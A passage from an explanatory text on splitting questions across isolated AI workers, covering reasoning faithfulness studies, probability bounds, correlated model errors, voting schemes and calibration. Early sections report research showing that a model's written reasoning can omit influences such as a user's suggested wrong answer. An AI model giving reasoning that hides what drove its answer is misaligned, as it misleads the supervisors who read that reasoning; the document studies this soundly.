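Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether isolation protects a language model from such influences. Their model shared its base with Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model of that year, and answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets. They compared three methods:

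- Chain of thought: the model reasons step by step and then answers, all in one context.
- Chain-of-thought decomposition: the model writes subquestions and answers them, also in one context.
- Factored decomposition: the model writes subquestions, answers each in a separate context without the main question, and then answers the main question using the subanswers. A later subquestion can include an earlier answer.

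The study tested how faithfully the model's written reasoning reflected what led it to its answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so the tests were indirect. One test cut the reasoning short and measured how much of it the model needed to reach the same answer. Another checked whether inserting mistakes into the reasoning changed the answer. In a third, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy came from an influence that the reasoning left out.

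| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The last two columns come closest to showing the effect of isolation, because both methods use subquestions. When the model split the question in a single context, the suggestion lowered its accuracy even more than with ordinary chain of thought. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts cut that loss by more than two thirds, but it also lowered accuracy without the suggestion by 2 to 5 points in all four question sets. Some loss remained, perhaps because the model still saw the suggestion when writing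 the subquestions and when giving the final answer. In another test, where the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A", all three methods were about equally resistant to that pattern.

Whether isolation improves accuracy therefore depends on how often questions contain something misleading. By these averages, factored decomposition would be more accurate than chain of thought only if users suggested a wrong answer to more than about 35 percent of questions. Below that level, its main benefit is that the final answer depends more on the reasoning a supervisor can read, but that dependence also makes a wrong subanswer more likely to change the final answer.

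Radhakrishnan and colleagues also saw the model write subquestions that made no sense on their own. It sometimes repeated one without correcting it and again received no useful answer.

### Results on newer models

The faithfulness gains look smaller in a partial replication on models from 2026. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, rebuilt factored decomposition for two sizes of Qwen3.5 and one of Gemma-4. They used 100 questions designed to elicit social bias. For example, one question describes two women on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which woman knew the material she was supposed to present.

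For each detail in a question, the researchers measured how much changing it affected the model's answer and how often the model's explanations cited it as a reason. The correlation between the two rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for the smaller Qwen model, from 0.73 to 0.78 for the larger one and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped in every case. A second measure, how well the explanations helped another model predict answers to altered questions, improved slightly for both Qwen models and fell for Gemma.

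For the larger Qwen model, 12 details influenced the answer far more than the explanations suggested, and isolating the subquestions did not reduce that number. Luo and colleagues point out that the model still sees the full input when it chooses its subquestions, so a bias can affect that choice even if no worker sees what caused it. They tested models with suggested answers, but did not combine this test with isolated subquestions, so their study does not show whether the strongest result from 2023 still holds.

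A strong model from 2025 also loses accuracy when it answers subquestions without their context. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, gave nine models 1,433 questions that each required several linked facts, along with subquestions that people had checked. The model answered all the subquestions in a single call in one version, and each in a separate call in another. The separate calls left out the main question and the other steps, though the researchers inserted earlier answers where a subquestion needed them.

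| Question set | GPT-5.1, whole question | Change with subquestions in one call | Change with isolated subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 84.6% | +3.2 | +2.4 |
| Mintaka | 86.2% | +0.7 | −4.0 |
| HotpotQA | 73.7% | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| CRAG | 65.0% | −1.2 | −3.1 |
| FRAMES | 72.4% | −0.3 | −6.5 |
| MuSiQue | 53.9% | +0.4 | −7.8 |

Isolation did worse than a single call on all six sets, and it did so with Gemini 2.5 Pro too. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did better with isolation on all six. A small model may gain more from a short, simple prompt than it loses from missing context, while a stronger one can use the context to notice that an early answer does not fit the later steps. However, the single-call version also included worked examples, so the differences may not come from context alone.

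### Judging arguments one step at a time

In these tests, the workers mostly lost sight of the main question. A worker can also lose evidence that would change how it interprets its part. In an experiment by Ought (2020), people judged arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews without reading the reviews.

For each review, an expert read the whole text and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and supporting quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Ought showed participants each step without the rest of the argument. For some steps, they estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given its quotes. For others, they judged the main claim on the assumption that its subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step.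 Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, as a pipeline does when its rule joins the premises with "and".

The experiment covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Participants who saw a claim without an argument gave a median estimate of 50 percent for both true and false claims. Using the step-by-step judgments, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones, for an accuracy of 69 percent. Ought chose the settings for combining the judgments after seeing the data, and other settings lowered accuracy to 59 or 55 percent. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent.

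To study the errors, Ought used a setting under which nine false claims passed. In eight of these, participants overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The reviewer was actually glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the missing evidence, because rebuttals had to be quotes and no quote states that something is absent.

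Other quotes were misleading without the rest of the review. In one case, quotes calling a film's characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the false claim that the film featured high-school activists. Several remarks elsewhere in the review, including one that a character was a college graduate, showed that the reviewer meant immature adults. Ought describes such claims as more than 60 percent likely to be true given the quote alone, but less than 10 percent likely given the whole review. The remarks that corrected the misleading impression could be spread over 5,000 characters, while a rebuttal was limited to 200.

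The same setting rejected 12 true claims. In half of them, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small argument. For example, a reviewer might praise a film by describing its heroine's bad days at length, with no single sentence that expresses approval.

Missing context did not cause all of the errors. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 wrong rejections, and participants often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought did not have a comparable group of participants judge the claims after reading the whole review, so the effect of missing context cannot be separated from the difficulty of the task. The experiment also did not show that arguments with subclaims worked better than arguments with quotes alone.

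Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, and Ought treated this as a source of error. When context changed a person's judgment, Ought called it "information contamination" and excluded people who reported it. The "kids" and "brats" example shows the risk of excluding them, because some of the context would have corrected the judgment.

### Evidence that bears on several premises

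Philosophers have a more general objection to judging claims one at a time. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. The prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and conditions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one assumption is wrong, but not which. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to all beliefs about the world. He argued that evidence bears on them together and that a person can keep any one belief by changing enough of the others. This view is called holism.

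In the drug trial, a surprisingly large benefit is also evidence about the randomisation. Suppose the randomisation records alone make it 90 percent likely that the randomisation was sound (P1). The trial then shows a benefit so large that a properly randomised trial would produce it 2 percent of the time and a badly randomised one 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of P1 falls to (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 47 percent. But the worker on P1 sees only the records and reports sound randomisation, while the worker on P2 sees only the results and reports a large benefit. Both answers are reasonable given what each worker saw, and the pipeline accepts both premises.

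P1 and P2 are still logically independent here, and neither worker's error caused the other's, so checking for those two kinds of independence would not reveal the problem.

Quine's view, taken strictly, would make every decomposition unsafe, since any fact could bear on any subquestion. In practice, many such links are too weak to matter. In the warranty claim, the technician's report usually adds nothing to the sales records. But if the technician finds eight years of wear on a machine recorded as sold last spring, someone should recheck the records.

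Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, represents such links by calling a proposition p relevant to a proposition q if people's judgments on p matter for forming the group's judgment on q. The independence condition from the earlier impossibility results treats each proposition as relevant only to itself. Dietrich's weaker condition requires the group's judgment on q to depend only on judgments on propositions relevant to q. Whoever applies the theory has to specify which propositions are relevant. If every proposition is relevant to every other, as Quine's view suggests, the condition rules nothing out.

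Dietrich handles premises that bear on other premises with a priority graph, which has no loops and shows which propositions the group should settle first. Earlier decisions then constrain later ones. A pipeline could settle the size of the benefit first and pass the result to the worker on P1. But bad randomisation is also a reason to distrust the measured benefit, and a graph without loops cannot represent both links. The builder has to choose one order or give both premises to one worker as a single subquestion.

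Some impossibility results remain under the weaker condition. Dietrich proves that when the propositions are connected in certain ways, only degenerate procedures, such as letting one member decide, satisfy both this condition and a unanimity condition. His unanimity condition applies only when members agree on the reasons as well as the judgment, so it would not require the group in the original drug-trial table to reject R, which the three agents reject for different reasons.

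### Giving context back

A builder can restore some context without showing every worker everything.

| What the worker receives | What it repairs | What it costs in independence |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit standard, such as two fewer strokes per 100 patients over five years | The unclear wording of P2 | All workers on P2 share any mistake in the standard |
| The purpose, here a decision about patients over 70 | Meaning and standard, without a fixed figure | Workers may lean towards the answer they expect on R, and all in the same direction |
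| Other subanswers | Links between premises, such as a suspiciously large benefit | One worker's mistake can spread to the others |
| The full record | Passages that make sense only together | Each worker can form its own view of R and adjust its answer to fit |

An explicit standard is usually the best place to start, because the worker can apply it without knowing what the answer is for. But someone must choose the figure in advance. If the hospital cannot say how many strokes a drug must prevent, the orchestrator will have to guess or tell the worker the purpose. Neither the standard nor the purpose would have revealed the suspicious benefit, because the worker on P1 would still have seen only the randomisation records. To notice it, the worker would have needed another subanswer or the full record.

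The 2023 experiment gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff in sharing all the context. When the model answered its subquestions in one context instead of separate ones, accuracy rose by 3.8 points, but a wrong suggestion from the user did about three times as much damage. None of the experiments above tested passing on only the purpose.

It may also be possible to remove only the misleading context. Luo and colleagues ask a model a question, use a second model to delete the details not credited in the first model's explanation, and ask again. On questions that included a suggested answer, this raised the correlation between the details that influenced Qwen3.5-9B's answers and those credited in its explanations from 0.27 to 0.87. An orchestrator could similarly delete a manager's remark that the drug probably works and still tell the workers about the patients. Luo and colleagues warn that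 details often depend on one another, so deleting one can change the meaning of the remaining text.

When the stakes justify a second call, the builder can run each subquestion without context, record the answer, and then run it with the context on a fresh copy of the worker. If the answers match, the missing context probably did not matter for that subquestion. If they differ, someone has to compare the reasons given. A worker that questions the randomisation because the benefit is implausibly large has used real evidence, but one that cites only the hospital's hopes for the drug has probably been swayed. Since a model's stated reasons can omit what influenced its answer, the builder should first test this method on trials whose flaws are known.

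## How errors and confidence add up across subanswers

Restoring context can make subanswers more reliable, but some will usually remain uncertain. A pipeline that records only yes or no discards that uncertainty. Suppose each worker in the drug trial assigns its premise an 80 percent probability of being true. If the pipeline accepts every premise that is more likely true than false, it accepts all three and reports that the trial supports giving the drug. Yet if the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. With ten independent premises at 95 percent each, the chance that all are true is about 60 percent.

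### How low and how high the chance can be

Without the extra assumption of independence, the workers' figures give only a range for the chance that all the premises are true. Each premise in the drug trial has a 20 percent chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 percent. The chance that all three are true is therefore at least 40 percent, and it is exactly 40 percent if no two premises are ever false together. It is at most 80 percent, because all three can be true only when P1 is. It reaches 80 percent if all three are false whenever one is.

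For any number of premises, the probability that all are true is at least 1 minus the sum of their probabilities of being false, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the probability of the least likely premise. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) apply the two-step version of these limits, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, to AI agents.

| Premises | Probability of each | Lowest chance that all are true | If independent | Highest |
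|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The lower limit comes from the same counting argument as the voting thresholds for premises, but with probabilities instead of shares of agents. So with ten equally likely premises, each must be more than 95 percent likely to guarantee that R is more likely true than false.

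### The preface paradox

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the statements and the admission cannot all be true. The author's probabilities can still be consistent. If the book makes 300 independent statements, each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 5 percent. The contradiction appears when the author turns each high probability into a plain belief and then combines the beliefs.

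A pipeline does the same whenever it joins accepted premises with "and", even if its agents agree about everything. If no two premises of the drug trial are ever false together, a single agent can consistently think each premise 80 percent likely and R only 40 percent likely. Asked yes-or-no questions, it would accept all three premises and reject R. A model that gives these answers in separate calls may therefore not be contradicting itself, and the builder can check by asking it for probabilities.

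Philosophers disagree about what the author should believe. Some hold that a person can rationally believe each statement without believing all of them together. Others hold that belief requires more than high probability. A pipeline can avoid this dispute by passing on the probabilities themselves. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) takes a premise-based approach to combining group members' probabilities.

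### What a confidence figure can refer to

A confidence figure on an assembled answer could mean the chance that every subanswer is right or the chance that the conclusion is right, and these can differ widely. Suppose the worker on P3 answers no, the other two workers answer yes, and each is 80 percent sure. If the premises are independent, all three subanswers are right 51 percent of the time. But the pipeline rejects R, which is a mistake only if all three premises are true. That has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 13 percent, so the conclusion is 87 percent likely to be right.

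When all three workers answer yes, the difference comes from the connection rule. R can be false even though the premises are true, for example because the rule ignores bleeding. It can also be true although a premise is false. If a is the chance that all the premises are true, then:

Chance of R = a × (chance of R if all premises are true) + (1 − a) × (chance of R if at least one is false)

If a is 51 percent and the other two chances are 90 and 25 percent, R is about 58 percent likely.

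The confidence that a pipeline reports may match neither chance. It could be the product of the workers' figures, their average, or a number that the last agent states. To check these figures, a builder has to compare them with outcomes. They are calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right. Lin and colleagues point out that calibration is not enough. A pipeline that is right 60 percent of the time could report 60 percent confidence for every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that figure to tell right answers from wrong ones.

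### Why the probabilities have to be conditional

Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying calibrated confidences in individual steps does not guarantee a calibrated confidence in the whole task. In their example, an agent takes two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50 percent in each is calibrated, and the product is 25 percent. But the agent completes the task half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

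Multiplication gives the right result if each probability takes the earlier premises as true:

Chance that all are true = (chance of P1) × (chance of P2 if P1 is true) × (chance of P3 if P1 and P2 are true)

This holds however the premises depend on one another. Suppose P1 is 80 percent likely, P2 is 85 percent likely if P1 is true, and P3 is 90 percent likely if both are true. The chance that all three are true is then 61 percent, even if each premise on its own is only 80 percent likely. To get the figure for P2, the orchestrator can ask the worker on that premise how likely a large enough benefit is if the researchers properly randomised the trial. The worker has to be told that randomisation matters, but doesn't need to know whether it was sound.

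Each probability also has to reflect all the evidence. For instance, the suspiciously large benefit reduced the probability of P1 from 90 to 47 percent. A pipeline that still multiplied by 0.9 would give R almost twice the probability it should have.

Few studies have measured how strongly steps depend on one another. Lin and colleagues found a clear positive link between steps in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which each action builds on earlier ones. For both models they tested, multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated how often the agent got beyond the first few steps without an error. In chains of factual questions, they found only weak evidence of a link, and only in one of four conditions, when the model worked through the chain in a shared context. Multiplying may therefore be a fair approximation for short pipelines with isolated workers, as long as the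 evidence for one premise does not bear on another.

### When models make the same mistakes

Workers that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and even different models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. When one model was apparently built on the other, the figure was 97 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models does not solve the problem.

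Two studies found that errors are correlated across language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while those between human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The paper attributes the majority vote's lower score to the shared errors, but giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may also have contributed.

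These studies measure shared mistakes on the same question, which make votes on a premise less informative. Suppose a premise is as likely to be true as false, and five workers, each with a reliability of 0.9, all accept it. If their errors are independent, the premise is more than 99.99 percent likely to be true. If the workers are copies that always agree, it is only 90 percent likely to be true.

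By contrast, mistakes shared across premises raise the chance that all subanswers are right. If five copies always agree on each premise but err independently across premises, they do no better than a single worker, which accepts a true R 72.9 percent of the time. If the copies also misjudge all three premises in the same trials and none in the others, the figure rises to 90 percent. A builder therefore has to measure how mistakes correlate within each premise separately from how they correlate across premises.

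### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make a conclusion look far less likely than it is. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage, Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the nomination, and he won it the next year. One result does not prove a forecast wrong, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example in 2016 to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that someone can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

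Yudkowsky gave several reasons why such estimates come out too low. People forget to condition later probabilities on success at earlier stages, although a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed. They also avoid probabilities close to 100 percent. If ten workers each report 90 percent for their own premise when it deserves 99, the product is 35 percent instead of 90.

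Finally, people overlook other ways to reach the outcome. The drug-trial rule, for instance, left out the older patients' own results, which could replace P2 and P3. Suppose these results have a 60 percent chance of showing a large enough benefit, independently of the other premises, and R still requires sound randomisation. The chance of R is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.36 × 0.4), or about 68 percent, compared with 51 percent when R depends on all three premises. Here 0.36 is the chance that at least one of P2 and P3 is false, and 0.4 is the chance that the older patients' results do not show a large enough benefit.

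The reply to Yudkowsky is that some conclusions do require every premise, such as the warranty claim or a mathematical proof, which fails if any step it relies on is invalid. For such conclusions, a low product may be correct. People also make the opposite mistake of judging a conjunction too probable. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman, and most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Whether to trust an estimate therefore depends on whether the conclusion could be true without each premise and whether the probabilities are conditional, not on the number of stages.

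### A million steps without an error

A pipeline that needs every step to be right can still succeed if each step is extremely reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed this with a system named MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that language models working alone rarely got past five or six disks.

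MAKER gives every move to a separate agent, which sees the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent returns the next move and the resulting position. The system then decides each step as follows:

1. It samples an answer from the model.
2. It discards the answer if it is too long or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model has become confused.
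3. It counts the remaining answers as votes and keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next agent.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the step is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The table applies this formula with p = 0.998.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
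|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 4 in 1 million | 1.5% |
| 3 | 8 in 1 billion | 99.2% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 500 times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and required a lead of three votes. The system completed the puzzle without error.

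This way of voting also needs fewer samples in short pipelines, because it stops early when the votes agree. With a reliability of 0.9 and a lead of three, it would need an average of 3.7 votes per premise in the drug trial and would accept a true R 99.6 percent of the time. Under the Condorcet model, five votes on each premise would lead to accepting a true R 97.5 percent of the time.

But the puzzle suits this method unusually well. Each step has one correct answer under the given strategy, the system can compare answers by exact match, and a short description of the disks gives an agent all the context it needs. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so they tested agents' ability to carry out a plan but not to make one. The steps were similar in difficulty, and the model's errors were mostly independent. In two runs on 10,000 sampled steps, the model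 got no step wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting, and discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as "stochastic redundancy", meaning that the system repeats a random draw. Repetition corrects occasional slips but not systematic mistakes. If a model misreads P2 in 60 percent of its samples, more votes will make the wrong answer more likely to win.

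### Carrying uncertainty through a pipeline

Researchers have tried to track uncertainty as it passes from one agent to the next, and they often measure the result by expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by their stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Zero is perfect, and 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

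Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, estimated the uncertainty of three agents that planned a search, evaluated the evidence and wrote the answer. They combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which probabilities depend on which others, and treated the overall answer as a failure if any stage failed. They tested two small OpenAI models on only 200 questions from each of two sets, StrategyQA and the harder HotpotQA. The rule predicted far too many failures on StrategyQA, with calibration errors of 0.48 and 0.49 for the two models. The answers were often right even when a stage was uncertain, which is an example of the multiple-stage problem. On HotpotQA, the errors were 0.14 and 0.11, perhaps because the models failed often enough to match the pessimistic estimates.

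Other systems model the dependence more closely. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has a language model group related factors under a shared hidden cause, so two factors with the same cause no longer count as separate evidence. It then averages the result with an estimate that treats the factors as independent. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) attaches uncertainty to intermediate steps and passes it on, so a system can stop or recheck a doubtful step before it affects the final answer.

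Confidence in a run can also be learned from complete runs instead of combined from the confidence in each subanswer. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) extract 48 features from the probabilities a model assigned to its own words, such as how its certainty changed between steps. A simple statistical model then uses these features to estimate whether the run succeeded. The table compares these estimates with the agent's stated confidence.

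| | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | HLE (very hard expert questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Calibration error, learned estimate | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, learned estimate | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

The agent got most HLE questions wrong, so low estimates for nearly every answer would have been well calibrated. This makes the very low calibration error on HLE less impressive, and by AUROC the method was only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The estimates also transferred unevenly. A model trained on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.070 on HotpotQA but 0.304 on GPQA. A builder therefore needs finished runs with known outcomes on similar tasks.

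An average can hide large errors in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 HotpotQA questions and state after each step how likely its final answer was to be right. The overall calibration error was 0.125, but the agent's confidence was 17 points too low on average at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, which few runs reached. Multiplying the agent's confidence in its separate steps gave an error of 0.084, and an estimate based only on the number of steps so far gave 0.046. The agent ran on an open model from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current systems. The comparison is easy to repeat, though, and a pipeline's confidence scores are not worth reporting unless they are better calibrated than an estimate based on the step count.

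### Reporting confidence in an assembled answer

None of these experiments used a written rule to combine yes-or-no answers from isolated workers. Someone building a pipeline that does this can use the arithmetic together with a record of past results. The example uses the drug trial, with each premise 80 percent likely.

1. **Correct each worker's probability.** Compare the worker's past figures with known answers. If it was right 80 percent of the time when it said 90, use 80. Treat agreeing copies of one model as little more than one vote unless tests show that they make different mistakes.
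2. **Calculate the limits.** All three premises are true with a probability between 40 and 80 percent. If the hospital would act only at 90 percent, it can stop here, unless R could be true in some other way.
3. **Ask for conditional probabilities.** Give the workers the evidence that bears on several premises, and ask about each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. With the figures used above, 80, 85 and 90 percent, the product is 61 percent.
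4. **Allow for faults in the rule.** If R is 90 percent likely when all the premises are true and 25 percent likely otherwise, the chance of R is 0.61 × 0.9 + 0.39 × 0.25, or about 65 percent. At the two limits from step 2, it would be 51 and 77 percent.
5. **Compare the result with past assembled answers.** About 65 percent of the answers that the pipeline reported with this confidence should have been right. Check short and long chains of premises separately, so that errors in opposite directions do not cancel out.
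6. **Report the estimate, the range and the main source of doubt.** The hospital could read: "The trial supports giving the drug to patients over 70 with a probability of about 65 percent, or 51 to 77 percent if we assume nothing about how the premises depend on one another. All three premises are true with a probability of about 61 percent. The least certain is whether the researchers properly randomised the trial."

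## Checking the assembled answer against a judgment of the whole question

A pipeline's record on past questions shows how far to trust it in general, but not whether it has gone wrong on the current question. To check, a builder can ask another agent the whole question and compare its answer with the assembled one. In the drug trial example, that agent would read the full trial record and say whether the trial supports giving the drug to patients over 70, without first settling P1, P2 and P3.

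### The checking procedure

1. **Run the pipeline and store its answer.** The orchestrator writes down the rule before any subanswers arrive.
2. **Ask for a whole-question judgment.** Give a fresh agent the main question and all the evidence, but not the subanswers, the rule or the assembled answer. Let it reply yes, no or "cannot tell", and ask for its reasons.
3. **Compare the two answers.** If they match, report the assembled answer.
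4. **Locate any disagreement.** Once the judge's answer is on record, show it the premises, the subanswers and the rule, and ask which of them it rejects.
5. **Revise or abstain.** The judge's reply indicates what to look at again.

| The judge's reply | What to do |
|---|---|
| It rejects a premise and cites evidence that the worker did not have | Ask a fresh worker about that premise, with the evidence |
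| It accepts every premise but still rejects R | Check the rule |
| It finds a mistake in its own reading of the record | Withdraw the whole-question judgment |
| It gives no reason that anyone can check | Abstain, or report both answers |

The judge has to answer before it sees the pipeline's result, or it may lean towards that result. It should also run on a different model from the workers if possible, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

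Suppose the judge accepts P1, P2 and P3 but answers no because of the bleeding, which the drug-trial rule doesn't cover. The builder should then add a premise about harm and have a worker settle it. Reversing the pipeline's answer instead would leave open whether the benefit outweighs the bleeding.

A builder who keeps revising until the two answers match has in effect replaced the pipeline with the judge. To avoid this, the builder should revise only for reasons that would have counted even if the judge had agreed with the pipeline, and should abstain if one round of revision does not resolve the disagreement. It also helps to re-examine a sample of cases where the answers matched, because the comparison cannot reveal a mistake that both made.

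### Provisional votes in groups

A builder who revises a premise because the judge rejects R reasons like a group that keeps its vote against the conclusion and gives up a premise. This is called modus tollens, and Pettit notes that lawyers had neglected it as irrelevant to courts.

It is also inappropriate in the warranty claim, because a judge's feeling that the manufacturer ought to pay is no reason to change the purchase date. In the drug trial, however, a well-informed reader's doubts about R are evidence that a premise or the rule is wrong.

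List and Pettit later described groups that take a provisional vote, review what it commits them to, and then decide which judgment to give up. They have also said they never meant the mechanical premise-based procedure, which derives the conclusion without this review, to be the default. A decomposition pipeline follows that mechanical procedure if it doesn't check its assembled answer against a judgment of the whole question.

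Looking back does not tell a group which judgment to change, as the votes in the original drug-trial table showed. In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen defends a deliberative procedure for such conflicts, arguing that it encourages members to share information and leads to the outcomes most acceptable to them. A pipeline needs accuracy more than acceptability, but sharing information could improve accuracy too. If agent 1 explains how the doctors could guess who would receive the drug, the other two agents can check that claim in the records. The discussion should start only after the judge has answered, or the judge's answer will no longer be independent.

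### What one disagreement is worth

How much the judge's no should count depends on how reliable it is compared with the pipeline. Take the drug-trial pipeline in which five agents, each 90 percent reliable, vote on every premise. It says yes, and a judge who is 70 percent reliable says no. If R was as likely to be true as false beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

Odds of R = (chance of the pipeline's yes if R is true ÷ chance if R is false) × (chance of the judge's no if R is true ÷ chance if R is false)

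= (0.975 ÷ 0.0084) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 50

Odds of 50 to 1 mean R is still about 98 percent likely. The pipeline's yes alone would have made it 99 percent likely, so the judge's objection hardly matters.

This calculation assumes the rule is right. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that the rule is wrong, in which case the pipeline's answer is no better than a coin toss. The chance that the pipeline answers yes is then 0.85 × 0.975 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 90 percent, if R is true, and 0.85 × 0.0084 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 8.2 percent, if R is false. If the pipeline answers yes and the judge answers no, R is only about 82 percent likely.

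With the same figures, the disagreement raises the chance that the rule is wrong from 15 to about 23 percent. If the pipeline's yes is mistaken, the cause is a wrong rule in about 91 percent of cases, because five reliable agents rarely get a premise wrong together. A builder with reliable agents should therefore usually check the rule before asking the subquestions again.

These numbers are illustrations and depend on several assumptions:

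- If R is false and the rule is right, exactly one premise is false.
- The five agents' mistakes are independent of one another and across premises.
- The judge is right 70 percent of the time whether R is true or false, and given the truth about R, its mistakes are independent of the pipeline's.
- The rule is as likely to be wrong when R is true as when it is false, and a wrong rule does not affect the judge.

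The last assumption is the easiest to break, since the judge may overlook the same thing as the orchestrator. Suppose the pipeline and the judge both answer yes. If their mistakes are independent, R is about 96 percent likely. But if the judge always gives the same answer as the pipeline when the rule is wrong, R is only about 89 percent likely. That is less than the 92 percent justified by the pipeline's yes alone, because a shared fault makes agreement more likely.

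### Disagreement as a signal to abstain

Madhwal and colleagues tested a check of this kind in their study of isolated subquestions, in which language models answered factual questions from memory. They label the whole question Direct, the subquestions asked in one call Assistive, and the subquestions asked in isolation Incremental. One question is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its subquestions are which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which of those capitals is northernmost.

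The model answers the question twice, once directly and once through subquestions, and abstains if the two answers differ in meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether they differ. The method needs no training and does not rely on the model's stated confidence.

The researchers scored the check by how well it detected wrong Direct answers. Precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the check rejected. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and a perfect score is 1. The table compares the check with two simpler methods on GPT-5.1. One is to ask the model whether it is sure of its answer, and the other is to show it 15 examples and let it say "I don't know".

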